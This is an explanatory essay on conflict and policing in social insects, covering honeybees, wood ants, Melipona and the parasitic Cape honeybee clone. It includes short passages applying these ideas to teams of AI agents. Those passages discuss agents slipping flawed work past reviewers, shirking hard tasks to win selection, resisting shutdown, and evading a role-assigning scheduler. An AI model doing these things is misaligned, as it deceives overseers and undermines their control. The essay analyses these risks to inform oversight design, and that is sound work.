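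Hammond and Keller found no significant link after correcting for similarities between closely related species, and the trend ran slightly opposite to the prediction. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of these they produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that the harm worker reproduction does to the colony was an important reason for policing. Laying eggs and competing for dominance take time that workers could spend foraging, and the colony may end up with more male larvae than it can rear. If the harm is great enough, policing can benefit workers even when the queen has mated only once.

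Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a comparison of 109 species, separate from their paper on enforced altruism. Its abstract, which Ratnieks reproduces in the lecture, gives these results:

| Workers' relatedness to the males | Species with worker policing | Average share of males that are workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the queen's sons | 7 of 7 | 0.14% (15 species) |
| Closer to other workers' sons | 7 of 34 (including species with equal relatedness) | 14% (75 species) |

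The difference remained significant after accounting for shared ancestry. Policing by the queen showed the opposite pattern. It was absent where workers were more closely related to her sons and common elsewhere.

The two comparisons conflict less than their conclusions imply. The later study found almost no workers' sons in species whose workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but at most seven of Hammond and Keller's 50 species were of this kind. Both comparisons also show that queens produce most males even in species whose workers are more closely related to other workers' sons. Closer relatedness to the queen's sons probably makes worker policing very likely, but policing also occurs without it and needs another explanation in those species.

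Relatedness alone cannot explain why workers produce far more of the males in one bumblebee species than in another. For *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae*, Huth-Schwarz, León and colleagues (2011) tested males from five Mexican colonies whose queens had mated once or twice. About 85% were workers' sons. The figure is under 5% in the European buff-tailed bumblebee, whose queens usually mate once, even though relatedness within the colony is similar in both species.

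Comparing colonies of the same species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. Foster and Ratnieks reported in 2000 that workers of the Saxon wasp police each other when their queen has mated more than once but not when she has mated once. They studied only nine colonies, and Olejarz and colleagues note that Bonckaert and colleagues (2011) looked for the pattern again and did not find it. Hammond and Keller list four ant species in which male parentage within the species contradicted the prediction. In three of them, workers adjusted the colony's sex ratio to relatedness, so they apparently had information about relatedness but did not use it for policing.

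Olejarz and colleagues also criticise researchers for counting policing as support for the relatedness argument in species whose queens mate with many males, but attributing it to efficiency or something else in species whose queens mate with only one. Studies that infer policing from a lack of workers' sons have another weakness, because the workers may not have laid any eggs.

### How small changes in efficiency can reverse the prediction

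Olejarz and colleagues modelled relatedness and efficiency together. For each possible proportion of policing workers, their model uses the fraction of males that are the queen's sons and the colony's output of young queens and males. Output is set at 1 for a colony with no policing. The researchers calculated whether a gene for policing can spread when it is rare and whether it can persist once every worker has it.

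When a colony's workers have two fathers, relatedness neither favours nor opposes policing, so a dominant gene for policing can spread if policing raises the colony's output by any amount. With one father, relatedness opposes policing, but in one example the gene still spreads if output is 0.1% higher when half the workers police and 0.31% higher when all of them do. With three fathers, relatedness favours policing, but a drop in output of 0.1% when a third of the workers police and 0.21% when half do is enough to stop the gene from spreading.

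These thresholds are so low partly because the model assumes that policing works well even when only some workers do it. In the example with one father, the queen produces 99% of the males when only half the workers police. If she produced 75% at that point, and output rose in a straight line with the share of workers that police, the model's formula would require a gain in output of nearly 7% once every worker polices. More generally, relatedness alone gives a reliable prediction only when policing has almost no effect on output.

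Policing could raise or lower a colony's output. It destroys potential offspring, takes time and sometimes kills queen-laid eggs by mistake, but it may also recover food and make laying less worthwhile for workers. Olejarz and colleagues say that reliable measurements of the overall effect are hard to find. An effect of a few tenths of a percent would be very difficult to detect in real colonies, so counting fathers alone is unlikely to settle the dispute over relatedness and efficiency.

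### An ant that polices only when its colony is large

Researchers can hold relatedness constant by studying the Florida carpenter ant. Each colony has one queen that has mated once, so workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to their brothers, and this does not change as the colony grows. Moore and Liebig tested workers at three stages of colony growth. They gave the workers eggs from their own queen, from an established queen in another colony and from workers of other colonies, then counted the eggs left after 24 hours.

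In colonies of 60 to 80 workers, the ants tolerated all three kinds of egg, and the median survival of worker-laid eggs was 90%. In colonies of more than 1,000, they destroyed every worker-laid egg but left nearly all of their own queen's eggs. By the relatedness argument, workers should not police at either size. The efficiency argument does not fit easily either. A small colony is more likely to die and has more to lose from each worker that stops working, so by that argument small colonies should police most strictly.

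Moore and Liebig offer two explanations, which may both be true. First, workers in a small colony may have no reason to lay eggs, because using resources on a few males now could prevent the colony from growing and producing far more later. Workers in these colonies had undeveloped ovaries, and the colonies produced no males. Second, the ants may lack a usable cue for telling queen-laid eggs from worker-laid ones. The compounds associated with fertility made up a median of 35% of the hydrocarbons on eggs from queens of large colonies, 12% on eggs from queens of small colonies and 3% on worker-laid eggs. When workers from large colonies receive a young queen's eggs, they destroy them as often as worker-laid ones. If workers in a small colony followed the same rule, they would eat their own queen's eggs.

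A poor sense of smell is unlikely to explain why small colonies don't police eggs. Ants from these colonies attacked workers from other colonies in 29 of 30 trials, although colonies differ chemically much less than an established queen's eggs differ from worker-laid ones. Small colonies did not police even when Moore and Liebig gave them worker-laid eggs and eggs with an established queen's full coating, so the ants' response to the cue must also change as the colony grows.

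### Deterrence and shared interest

Policing prevents workers' sons from growing up, but it could also make workers less likely to lay in the first place. Wenseleers and Ratnieks looked for this effect in the honeybee and nine wasps. They counted workers as reproductive if they had active ovaries, with a developing egg at least half the size of a mature one. Six of the ten species show the range:

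| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Relatedness among workers | Reproductive workers, with a queen | Reproductive workers, without a queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 98.4% | 0.30 | 0.07% | 36% |
| Common wasp | 100% | 0.51 | 1.0% | 30% |
| European hornet | 98.0% | 0.68 | 2.8% | 12% |
| Norwegian wasp | 94.1% | 0.71 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Saxon wasp | 87.5% | 0.62 | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| A paper wasp (*Polistes chinensis*) | 41.4% | 0.75 | 32% | 26% |

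Across all ten species, fewer workers were reproductive where policing was more effective (correlation −0.94). If workers refrained from reproducing mainly to help close relatives, fewer should also be reproductive where relatedness is higher. In colonies with a queen, more workers were reproductive where relatedness was higher (correlation +0.82). In colonies without a queen, where policing normally stops, fewer were (−0.79), as expected from kinship. Wenseleers and Ratnieks explain the reversal by noting that species with low relatedness tend to police more effectively, which hides the direct effect of kinship while the queen is alive.

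The sample has only ten species, nine of them from one family of wasps. Losing a queen changes policing, but it also removes her scent and her eggs. In the Norwegian, Saxon and paper wasps, the share of reproductive workers hardly rises or even falls without a queen, so policing does not seem to be deterring many workers from reproducing. The evidence for deterrence is strongest in the honeybee and its closest matches among the wasps, where the share rises from about 1% or less to around a third.

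Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many workers should lay if nobody polices. A worker that switches from working to laying gains by replacing some of the colony's males with her own sons, and loses because the colony raises fewer queens and males without her work. The more workers already lay, the smaller the gain and the larger the loss. In a large colony where workers produce most of the males, the two balance when the share of laying workers is:

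(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

Here *r* is again the relatedness among workers. The formula gives 14% when the queen has mated once, 33% when twice and 54% when ten times. In honeybee colonies without a queen, the figure is 36%, which is lower than the predicted 54% but hundreds of times higher than the 0.07% in colonies with one. Relatedness can therefore explain why many honeybee workers would work without coercion, but not why nearly all of them work.

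Deterrence and shared interest can both keep workers from laying eggs while policing is in place. A deterred honeybee worker would still pass on more copies of her genes through a son than through a brother, but laying is not worthwhile when her nestmates will eat the egg. Workers with a shared interest in raising only the queen's brood would refrain even without policing. Removing the policing distinguishes the two cases, and in honeybees the restraint does not last without it. The small carpenter ant colonies may be an example of shared interest, since their workers refrain from laying although nobody destroys worker-laid eggs.

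Honeybee deterrence also acts over many generations. Policing workers eat the egg but leave its mother alone, and the deterrence doesn't require her to learn from the loss. Genes that make workers lay eggs when the colony has a queen leave few copies, so over time fewer workers try. Some ants act against the offender directly. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, one mated worker does most of the breeding. Ratnieks and colleagues describe how, when a high-ranking worker challenges her, low-ranking workers take turns holding the challenger down with her legs spread, sometimes for several days. The challenger then loses her rank and her chance to breed. This treatment changes her behaviour within her lifetime.

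Relatedness matters even when workers are coerced. Wenseleers and Ratnieks think high relatedness was probably necessary for worker behaviour to evolve, and relatedness still influences whether workers gain by policing. But they claim that social sanctions are now the main reason so few workers in these species act selfishly.

### What mutual policing requires, and which parts AI agents have

Mutual policing works only if the offence leaves something that others can find, such as the egg a honeybee worker lays in an open cell. Other workers need a reliable cue to tell that egg from the queen's, and the colony must lose little when they act on the cue, as it does when they eat an egg that the queen can replace. The workers that police must also gain from doing so, either because they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons or because the colony becomes more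 productive.

AI agents that review each other's work often meet the first condition. In the software factory described in *Instant Software Factories*, reviewing agents see each proposed fix before it enters the product. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams cannot see one another's reasoning, but they don't need to, just as honeybee police can act on an egg without knowing the layer's motives. Actions that leave no trace in the shared workspace don't meet the condition, because a reviewer has nothing to inspect.

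A reliable cue is harder to provide. A failed test can expose faulty code, but no simple mark separates work that serves the principal from work that only appears to. If the author and the reviewer run on the same model, the reviewer may also accept the same mistaken argument that the author did. The carpenter ants grew used to worker-laid eggs, and a similar experiment could test whether AI reviewers begin to approve more flawed work after a long run of it. The ants are not evidence that language models would react in the same way, but a team that relies on review would need to know whether they do.

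Rejecting work takes a reviewing agent little effort, but another agent then has to redo it. If the team's score depends on speed, approving the work may be better for every agent being scored. Under a shared reward, a reviewer gains from catching an error that lowers the group's score. It gains nothing from catching a breach of the principal's wishes that leaves the score unchanged, and it loses by catching one that raises the score. Agents that review only because they are instructed to neither gain nor lose from the result, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that mutual critique did not reliably make their teams safer. Designers can reward the reviewer separately for the faults it finds, an option honeybees lack.

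Review can block a bad change without making the next one less likely. Honeybee policing deters workers from laying because selection has acted on its results for many generations. An AI agent may adjust to a rejection within the same task, but its underlying model does not change unless developers train it on the outcome. That training would reward agents for doing acceptable work, but it would equally reward them for getting unacceptable work past the reviewer. Policing similarly favours honeybee workers whose eggs escape detection, and some Cape honeybee workers lay such eggs.

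## Wood ants and stingless bees: conflicts over sex ratio and who becomes queen

Honeybee policing is so effective that a colony looks almost free of conflict. Colonies of some other species function well despite visible conflict. Wood ant workers kill some of their queen's sons. Colonies of *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees from the American tropics, rear about one female in five as a queen, and the workers kill nearly all of these queens.

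### Why workers and their queen prefer different sex ratios

A queen is related by 1/2 to both her sons and her daughters. If she mated once, her workers are related by 3/4 to their sisters and by 1/4 to their brothers. Trivers and Hare (1976), in *Haplodiploidy and the Evolution of the Social Insects*, combined these figures with R. A. Fisher's theory of the sex ratio, in which members of the rarer sex leave more descendants on average. If a population raises three new queens for every male, the average male mates with three queens and leaves three times as many descendants as he would if the sexes were equally common.

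The value of a young queen or male to a relative is therefore relatedness multiplied by expected mating success. If queens and males cost the same to raise, the values are:

| New queens per male in the population | Worker's value for a sister | Worker's value for a brother | Queen's value for a daughter | Queen's value for a son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
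| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

At a sex ratio of one to one, the queen gains nothing from a change, but workers gain by raising more sisters. They keep gaining until there are three sisters to each brother, when a brother's extra matings make up for his lower relatedness to them. At that ratio, a son is worth three times as much to the queen as a daughter. Trivers and Hare predicted that the actual ratio would show whether the queen or the workers had more power.

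The prediction concerns investment, because a new queen can weigh many times as much as a male. Colonies of the ant *Prenolepis imparis* raise about eight males for each new queen, yet the queens' combined weight is still greater. Trivers and Hare used dry weight to estimate investment in 21 ant species with one queen per colony. All 21 invested more in queens than in males, at ratios ranging from 1.57 to 8.88 and averaging 3.45 to 1. A detailed study of one species implied that dry weight overstates the investment in a queen by about a third. Applying that correction to every species would lower the average to about 2.6, which is still closer to the workers' preferred ratio than to the queen's.

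Slave-making ants provided another test. They steal pupae of other species, and the workers that emerge rear the slave-maker queen's brood. These workers are unrelated to that brood and gain nothing from favouring either sex, so the queen's preference for equal investment in males and females should prevail. Trivers and Hare examined two slave-making species and found that investment was roughly equal.

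Comparisons between species don't rule out other explanations. For example, if brothers compete to mate with the same few females, extra sons are wasted and the queen should also prefer daughters. Bumblebees have the opposite bias. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* cites a survey of 11 populations in which a median of 32% of investment went to queens. A better test would compare colonies within one population, where the ecology is similar but workers' relatedness to the brood differs.

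### What wood ant workers do under different queens

Some wood ant queens mate once and others mate several times, which makes this comparison possible. When a queen has mated with two males, her workers are on average only twice as closely related to a sister as to a brother, so they prefer a ratio of two females to one male.

Jacobus Boomsma and Alan Grafen showed in the early 1990s that workers usually do better by specialising in one sex than by raising both in their preferred ratio. Suppose the population invests 2.5 times as much in queens as in males. A brother is then worth 1/4 × 2.5 = 0.625 to any worker. A sister is worth 0.75 if the queen mated once, so workers should raise only sisters, but 0.5 if she mated twice, in which case they should raise only brothers. Biologists call this pattern a split sex ratio.

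Sundstrom, Chapuisat and Keller (1996), in *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, studied sex ratios in the wood ant *Formica exsecta*. In colonies whose queen had mated once, workers eliminated males and raised new queens instead, so the share of males fell between the egg stage and the later brood. Workers whose queen had mated several times did not do this.

In *Male reproductive success*, Keller, Sundström and Chapuisat (1997) studied *F. exsecta* and a related species, *F. truncorum*, in southern Finland. Colonies whose queens had mated several times raised mostly or only males, and only three such colonies of *F. exsecta* and four of *F. truncorum* yielded enough queen pupae for analysis. Colonies with multiply mated queens still produced about 32% of all new queens in *F. exsecta* and 30% in *F. truncorum*.

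This is strong evidence that workers act on their own genetic interests. A queen is equally related to her sons and daughters however often she mates, so her interests do not predict the difference. The good of the colony does not predict it either, since a second father does not make males more useful to the colony. The ratio also changes after the queen has laid her eggs, when the workers control the brood. The studies were observational, and queens that mate several times could differ in other ways, but any such difference would also have to explain why workers kill males only in colonies whose queen mated once.

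The workers' behaviour measurably affects queens' reproductive success. *Why do some social insect queens mate with several males?* (Fjerdingstad, Gertsch and Keller, 2002) cites research which found that multiply mated *F. truncorum* queens had 1.37 times the reproductive success of singly mated ones. Their workers raised more males, and each male had a higher reproductive value because the population had a surplus of females.

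Workers seem to respond to the mix of fathers in the colony without favouring their own full sisters. If they did, the father of most of the workers should have an even larger share of the new queens. Keller and colleagues found no such pattern. In the three *F. exsecta* colonies, the more successful father had 60–68% of the worker pupae and 58–67% of the queen pupae. His shares of workers and queens differed significantly in only one of the seven colonies across the two species. The queen mates before any of her workers exist, so the workers must infer how many mates she had, probably from how varied their nestmates smell.

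### How general is worker control?

Fjerdingstad and colleagues studied the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, in Lausanne, Switzerland, and Uppsala, Sweden. About 60% of the Lausanne queens had mated more than once, so the number of fathers varied enough between colonies for workers to respond to it. But colonies invested the same share in females whether their workers had one father or several, and the overall sex ratio was close to the queens' preferred one.

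*Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera* (Meunier, West and Chapuisat, 2008) combined the available studies of colonies within populations. Across seven species of ants and bees, differences in how much more closely workers were related to sisters than to brothers explained 20.9% of the variation in sex ratio between colonies. The correlation was 0.55 where a daughter had replaced the old queen and 0.37 where queens differed in their number of mates. The difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant, but it would make sense if workers can detect a new queen more easily than an extra father.

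Some of the remaining variation has a genetic cause. Lagunas-Robles, Purcell and Brelsford (2021), in *Linked supergenes underlie split sex ratio and social organization in an ant*, studied *Formica glacialis* in the Yukon, where colonies also specialise in one sex. They identified a supergene, a large block of DNA that ants inherit as a unit. One version was in 31 of 34 colonies that produced queens but only 4 of 34 that produced males. A split sex ratio alone therefore does not show that workers are responding to relatedness. The Finnish evidence is stronger because it links the split to the queen's matings and to the killing of males.

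Queens can also limit what workers can do, because workers cannot raise sisters from eggs the queen never laid. Luc Passera and colleagues demonstrated this in fire ants in 2001. They swapped queens between colonies that specialised in males and those that specialised in new queens, and each colony's brood shifted towards the sex ratio of the colony its replacement queen had come from. The swap changed the supply of female eggs without changing the workers' interests.

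### Melipona larvae that become queens

In *Melipona*, the conflict is over whether a larva becomes a queen or a worker. Workers put food into a wax cell, the queen lays an egg on it, and the workers seal the cell. Future queens and future workers grow in cells of the same size with similar amounts of food, so the adults have little control over which larvae become queens.

*Melipona* colonies reproduce by swarming. A young queen cannot found a nest alone, so a colony needs only one new queen for each swarm and occasionally one to replace its own. Yet across studies, an average of 22% of females develop into queens. A colony that reared 1,000 females and swarmed once would produce about 220 queens and need one or two. Workers kill the surplus queens soon after they emerge, so the colony loses bees that could have foraged or nursed if they had developed into workers.

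Ratnieks (2001), in *Heirs and spares*, calculated how many females should become queens if each larva's development serves its own genetic interests. A simple version of the calculation assumes that a fraction *z* of females become queens and that the number of swarms and males the colony produces is proportional to the fraction that become workers, 1 − *z*.

The places available at the head of a swarm are proportional to 1 − *z*, and *z* queens compete for them. One more larva that becomes a queen therefore has an expected share of (1 − *z*)/*z*. She takes that share from sisters related to her by 3/4, so her net gain is only a quarter of it. The colony meanwhile has one worker fewer, which costs it some swarms headed by sisters (related by 3/4) and some males (brothers, related by 1/4). Gain and loss balance when:

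(1 − 3/4) × (1 − *z*)/*z* = 3/4 + 1/4

The solution is *z* = 1/5, or 20%. If workers produce all the males, the value of those males to a larva rises from 1/4 to 3/4. A sister's son is related to the larva by 3/8, and Trivers and Hare showed that a male counts double when workers lay all the male eggs. This larger loss lowers *z* to 1/7, or about 14%. Ratnieks gives the same range of 14–20%, close to the observed 22%.

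*Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004) compares the surplus of queens to overgrazed common land, where each herder gains from adding an animal and everyone shares the damage. Relatedness reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If larvae were genetically identical, the gain in the equation would be zero and no larva would benefit from becoming a surplus queen.

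A close match between a predicted and an observed percentage does not prove that larvae control their caste. The Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr proposed in 1950 that a female becomes a queen only if she carries two different versions of each of two genes, which would cap the share of queens at about 25%. That mechanism could produce a similar figure, though it does not explain why selection has not replaced such a wasteful system. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees revisited* describes another possibility, that adult bees trigger queen development by adding a scented compound, geraniol, to the cells. Such a system could persist if many of the extra queens left to take over unrelated colonies, as happens in a related species, because the surplus would then partly benefit the adults.

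### Honeybees, and the power to act

A honeybee larva has even more to gain from becoming a queen. In a colony with ten fathers, her average relatedness to her sisters is only 0.3, and the same calculation puts the balance at 56% of females becoming queens. Actual colonies rear tens of thousands of workers and usually no more than a couple of dozen queens.

Honeybee workers can enforce this because they feed larvae throughout their growth. They build a few large cells for future queens and supply them with plenty of royal jelly. A larva in an ordinary cell gets a diet on which she cannot become a normal queen. Control of food can also explain why most larvae do not resist. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) argue that effective policing leaves immature females so little to gain that few try to develop as queens.

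*Melipona* workers also punish, by killing surplus queens, but this does not deter larvae in the same way. The colony still needs a queen and chooses her from those that have emerged, so a larva must become a queen to have even a small chance of being chosen. The calculation that 20% of larvae gain by becoming queens already includes the risk of being killed.

Relatedness determines what each party would gain, and control over eggs, food or development determines whether it can act:

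| Colony | Who would gain from a change | Who controls the outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood ant with a singly mated queen | Workers, from more sisters | Workers, who tend the brood | Workers kill males and raise mostly queens |
| Fire ant | Workers, from more sisters | Largely the queen, who determines the supply of female eggs | The sex ratio follows the queen |
| *Melipona* | Larvae, from becoming queens | Largely the larva in its sealed cell | About 22% of females become queens |
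| Honeybee | Larvae, from becoming queens | Workers, who feed the larvae | Almost all females become workers |

The comparison between *Melipona* and honeybees is the most informative. Honeybee larvae are less closely related than *Melipona* larvae and so have more reason to compete, yet far fewer of them become queens. Even workers that control the food cannot always determine which larvae become queens. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, workers build large cells for future queens, but a small share of the larvae in worker-sized cells develop into dwarf queens that can head a colony. Worker cells are so numerous that these dwarf queens outnumber the queens from large cells.

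### What unresolved conflict costs a colony

In *Melipona*, the conflict leaves the colony with fewer workers, since a fifth of the females never work. In wood ants, the loss depends on when workers kill the males. Killing an egg wastes little, while killing a large larva wastes most of the food it has eaten. Chapuisat, Sundstrom and Keller (1997), in *Sex-ratio regulation*, calculated how late *F. exsecta* workers could kill a brother and still gain by raising a sister in his place. In the field, many males survived until they were nearly ready to pupate, and some were by then too large for workers to gain by replacing them. Workers may kill them when food runs short and feed them to growing sisters, which would recover some of the food.

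Conflict can also damage traits that nobody disputes. Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, studied this with Fisher's model of adaptation. The model treats an organism as a point in space, with one dimension for each trait. A mutation that moves the point closer to the optimum tends to spread. In a conflict, the parties have different optima, and each mutation spreads according to the interests of the party whose genes it affects.

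In a hypothetical colony, sex ratio and nest temperature are each measured on an arbitrary scale. The queen's optimum is (0, 0) and the workers' is (2, 0), so they disagree about the sex ratio but agree about the temperature. The colony starts at (1, 0), one unit from each optimum.

A mutation in workers moves the colony to (1.5, 0.3). This makes the temperature worse for everyone, but it brings the workers from 1 to 0.58 units from their optimum, so the mutation can spread. A mutation in queens then moves the colony to (1, 0.5). This brings the queen from 1.53 to 1.12 units from her optimum, so it can spread too. The sex ratio is back where it started, but the temperature is off by 0.5, so the queen and the workers are each 1.12 units from their optimum instead of 1.

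Later mutations could correct the temperature, but further changes in the disputed trait could shift it again. The damage depends on mutations that affect both traits at once. If every mutation changed only one trait, any mutation that worsened the temperature would harm both sides, and selection would remove it. The model shows how such damage can arise, but nobody has shown how much of a real colony's inefficiency comes from it.

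### When AI agents have a reproductive stake

A wood ant worker has a stake in the sex ratio because it affects how many copies of her genes exist in later generations. An AI agent has a comparable stake if its behaviour affects which versions of agents get copied and those versions differ in something that copying preserves. That could be a model's weights (the numbers set by training), a set of instructions or a stored memory. Two agents running on the same model can therefore compete if a developer keeps the instructions of whichever one scores better.

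A developer might run teams with several versions of a coding agent and repeatedly keep the versions with the best individual scores. A version that takes the easy tasks and leaves hard ones to its teammates could then become more common even as the teams get worse. This is selection within groups, as in the colony whose workers lay eggs when they should be foraging, and it can happen even if the agents don't want to be copied.

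Being kept running is a weaker counterpart to reproduction. An agent gains nothing by running longer if it passes nothing on to later agents, just as a worker ant gains nothing by outliving her nestmates unless she reproduces or helps relatives. Running time matters if the agent writes notes that later agents inherit, or if its output becomes their training data. Computing power is similar to a larva's food, because it matters when the agents that get more of it are more likely to be copied.

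Agents have no such stake if they all run on one fixed model, stop when the task ends and leave nothing that influences which models or instructions the developer uses next. The same model remains afterwards, whichever agent runs longest or uses the most computing power. Agents on different models also have no stake if nobody uses the results to select or train them. Conflict of the kind seen in wood ants and *Melipona* does not arise in these teams, but their agents can still work against each other because they have different instructions or information. An agent may also try to avoid being shut down because it has a task to finish or because of habits from its earlier training.

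When agents do have a stake in an outcome, developers can remove that stake or control which agents can act on it. If agents choose their own roles and training rewards coordinators more than coders, too many may learn to become coordinators, much as too many *Melipona* larvae become queens. Scoring every agent by the team's result would remove the advantage of being a coordinator. A scheduler could instead assign the roles, much as honeybee workers control which larvae become queens by controlling their food. But coordinators would still be rewarded more, so training could still favour agents that find a way around the scheduler.

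## Cape honeybees: a worker lineage that escapes policing and destroys colonies

Policing stops honeybee workers from breeding only if other workers can recognise their eggs. The Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the southern tip of South Africa, has produced a lineage of workers whose eggs often go unrecognised. All the bees in this lineage descend from a single worker, and since about 1990 they have killed tens of thousands of colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, the African honeybee.

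### Workers that produce daughters without mating

A Cape worker's unfertilised eggs develop into females instead of males, because two of the nuclei formed in each egg fuse and give it a second set of chromosomes. This is called thelytoky. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (2016), it occurs in over 99% of the eggs of reproducing Cape workers and under 1% of unfertilised eggs in other populations.

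A Cape worker's daughter is nearly a clone of her mother, which changes the relatedness calculation used to explain policing. If the queen mated with ten males, a worker is related to the queen's daughters by 0.3 on average. Another worker's clonal daughter has the same genes as that worker, so the average is again 0.3, and relatedness does not favor eating one egg over the other. A worker is related to her own clonal daughter by 1, twice as closely as to a son.

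Many Cape workers police each other, although by this reasoning they should not. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found that both Cape and African colonies removed worker-laid eggs of either subspecies. In *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002) tested three Cape colonies with queens and reported that one did not police. Cape bees may police because it makes the colony more productive, or because they inherited the behaviour from ancestors whose workers laid male eggs.

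In an ordinary Cape colony, a clonal daughter who becomes a worker and never breeds is worth little to her mother. Delaplane (2018) explains in *Enigmatic Cape Bee* that the mother gains much more when the colony rears the daughter as its next queen. In the parasitic lineage, daughters can lay eggs without becoming queens.

### How the lineage spread

Beekeepers had moved Cape bees north before. *Usurpation of African Apis mellifera scutellata colonies by parasitic Apis mellifera capensis* (Martin, Wossler and Kryger, 2002) describes five colonies taken to Pretoria in 1928 and eight in 1977. Both times, Cape workers entered nearby African colonies, which then declined, but the Cape bees did not become widely established.

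In 1990, beekeepers moved about 400 Cape colonies to an area north of Pretoria, where migratory beekeepers bring thousands of African colonies for a few weeks each year to feed on flowering aloes. Other beekeepers took African colonies to the Cape to pollinate apples and then brought them back. Within two years, colonies were dying in many parts of the country. Martin and colleagues cite an estimate of over 50,000 lost colonies, while *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) gives 30,000.

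Geneticists traced the parasites to one founder because, apart from a few mutations, they found at most two versions of each DNA marker across the whole population. A worker has two sets of chromosomes, so a single worker could have carried all of these versions. Her descendants differ slightly because chromosomes exchange pieces while eggs form, so researchers call the lineage a "pseudo-clone".

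### From one intruder to a dead colony

A clone worker must first enter a host colony. Neumann and Hepburn describe an experiment with 12,034 marked workers from Cape, African and hybrid colonies in three separate groups of hives. Ten days later, 579 were in a different hive in their own group and 89 were in another group. Cape workers had changed groups more often than expected from navigation errors, so some may search for hosts. But over 80% of the Cape workers that changed groups came from one colony, and the clone seems to spread less readily than other Cape bees.

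The clone doesn't appear to have a special way past the guards at the hive entrance. Beekman, Wossler and colleagues, in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis) are not given differential treatment*, found that guards treated its workers like other intruders. Beekeepers probably do more to help it enter colonies, by smoking the guards during inspections, moving frames between hives and packing open hives together on trucks. Migratory beekeepers also have more infested colonies than hobbyists who keep their hives in one place.

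Once the intruder is inside, her ovaries become active. In most honeybee colonies, scents from the queen and brood keep workers' ovaries inactive. Martin and colleagues put newly emerged clone workers and African workers into an African colony with a queen. Not counting bees later removed for another study, 35 of 70 clone workers and ten of 40 African workers were still there after 40 days. All the remaining clone workers had active ovaries, and none of the African workers did. The queen had died about eight days before this count, but clone workers examined after six days, while she was alive, already had active ovaries.

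In colonies that the clone had invaded naturally, only 11% of its workers had fully active ovaries, probably because those already laying eggs suppress the others. The host queen may also contribute. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* (2018) reports that queens can suppress parasitic workers by regulating the workers' gland secretions.

Cape workers can also smell like queens. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (2020) lists queen-like secretions from glands in the head, along the abdomen and near the sting. These secretions lead other bees to treat the workers as "false queens", and bees sometimes back away from them as they would from a queen. Ovaries need a rich diet to develop, and in cage experiments Cape workers tend to receive food from workers of other subspecies.

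Host workers would benefit from destroying the clone's eggs, since they are unrelated to them. But *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) reports that these eggs escape the removal that is usual for worker-laid eggs in a colony with a queen. Neumann and Hepburn's review adds that hosts remove them less often than eggs laid by African workers. The clone's eggs survive better than those of ordinary Cape workers but not as well as those of Cape queens, so their imitation of queen eggs is imperfect. Delaplane's statement that neither subspecies removes Cape workers' eggs may fit the clone better than Cape workers in general, whose eggs Pirk and colleagues saw bees remove.

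African colonies are also less strict than European ones. Neumann and Hepburn report that about 20% of worker-laid eggs remained after 24 hours in African and Cape colonies, compared with 0.7% in the egg-transfer experiment on European honeybees. Neumann (2004), in *Inter- and intraspecific parasitism in honeybees (Apis mellifera L.)*, includes a test of whether distance from the queen matters. Researchers caged the queens of three African colonies in the lower box of the hive and put eggs from other African colonies into both boxes. After a day, these average numbers remained on each test comb:

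| Position in the hive | Queen-laid eggs left | Worker-laid eggs left |
|---|---|---|
| Lower box, near the queen | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Upper box | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Only the difference in the lower box was statistically significant. Caging the queens may have exaggerated the effect by reducing the spread of their scent. Still, the effect fits beekeepers' observation that the clone's brood usually appears first on the outermost frames, far from the queen. Nurse bees then give the larvae extra food, which makes the adults more queen-like.

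The colony declines because the clone workers do little of the colony's work. In nine of ten colonies that Martin and colleagues examined, clone workers made up about 22% of the adults but only 2.7% of the foragers. The host queen also disappears, and nobody has established why. In one colony she lived alongside egg-laying clone workers for at least 52 days, while in three others she was gone within about two weeks. In a survey of 120 infested colonies, researchers found queen cells in 48 but no adult queen in any.

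Without a queen, the colony produces no new host workers, and the remaining ones cannot feed all the clone's larvae. One colony had about 21,000 eggs but only 350 cells with larvae. The 120 colonies were at different stages of this decline:

| What the colony contained | Colonies | Average share of adults from the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, eggs, larvae and sealed brood | 24 | 19% |
| Adults, eggs and sealed brood, but no larvae | 18 | 50% |
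| Adults and eggs only | 5 | 89% |
| Adults only | 18 | about 100% |
| Nothing alive | 55 | – |

In Martin and colleagues' simulations, one intruder usually had 4,000 descendants in the colony within 53 to 108 days, depending on how many workers laid eggs and how fast they laid them. A real host colony produces roughly 3,000 to 10,000 clone workers before it collapses.

### Why killing the host did not stop the clone

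The clone cannot maintain a colony by itself, even though its workers are nearly identical genetically. An infested host colony dies after about nine weeks on average, and some of the workers have to reach a new host before it does. If each infested colony led to two more, a single one would produce 2,048 new infestations in the eleventh round, after just under two years. If each led to 0.8 more, a hundred infested colonies would fall to about nine over the same period. By moving hives, beekeepers may have raised the number of new infestations per infested colony above one.

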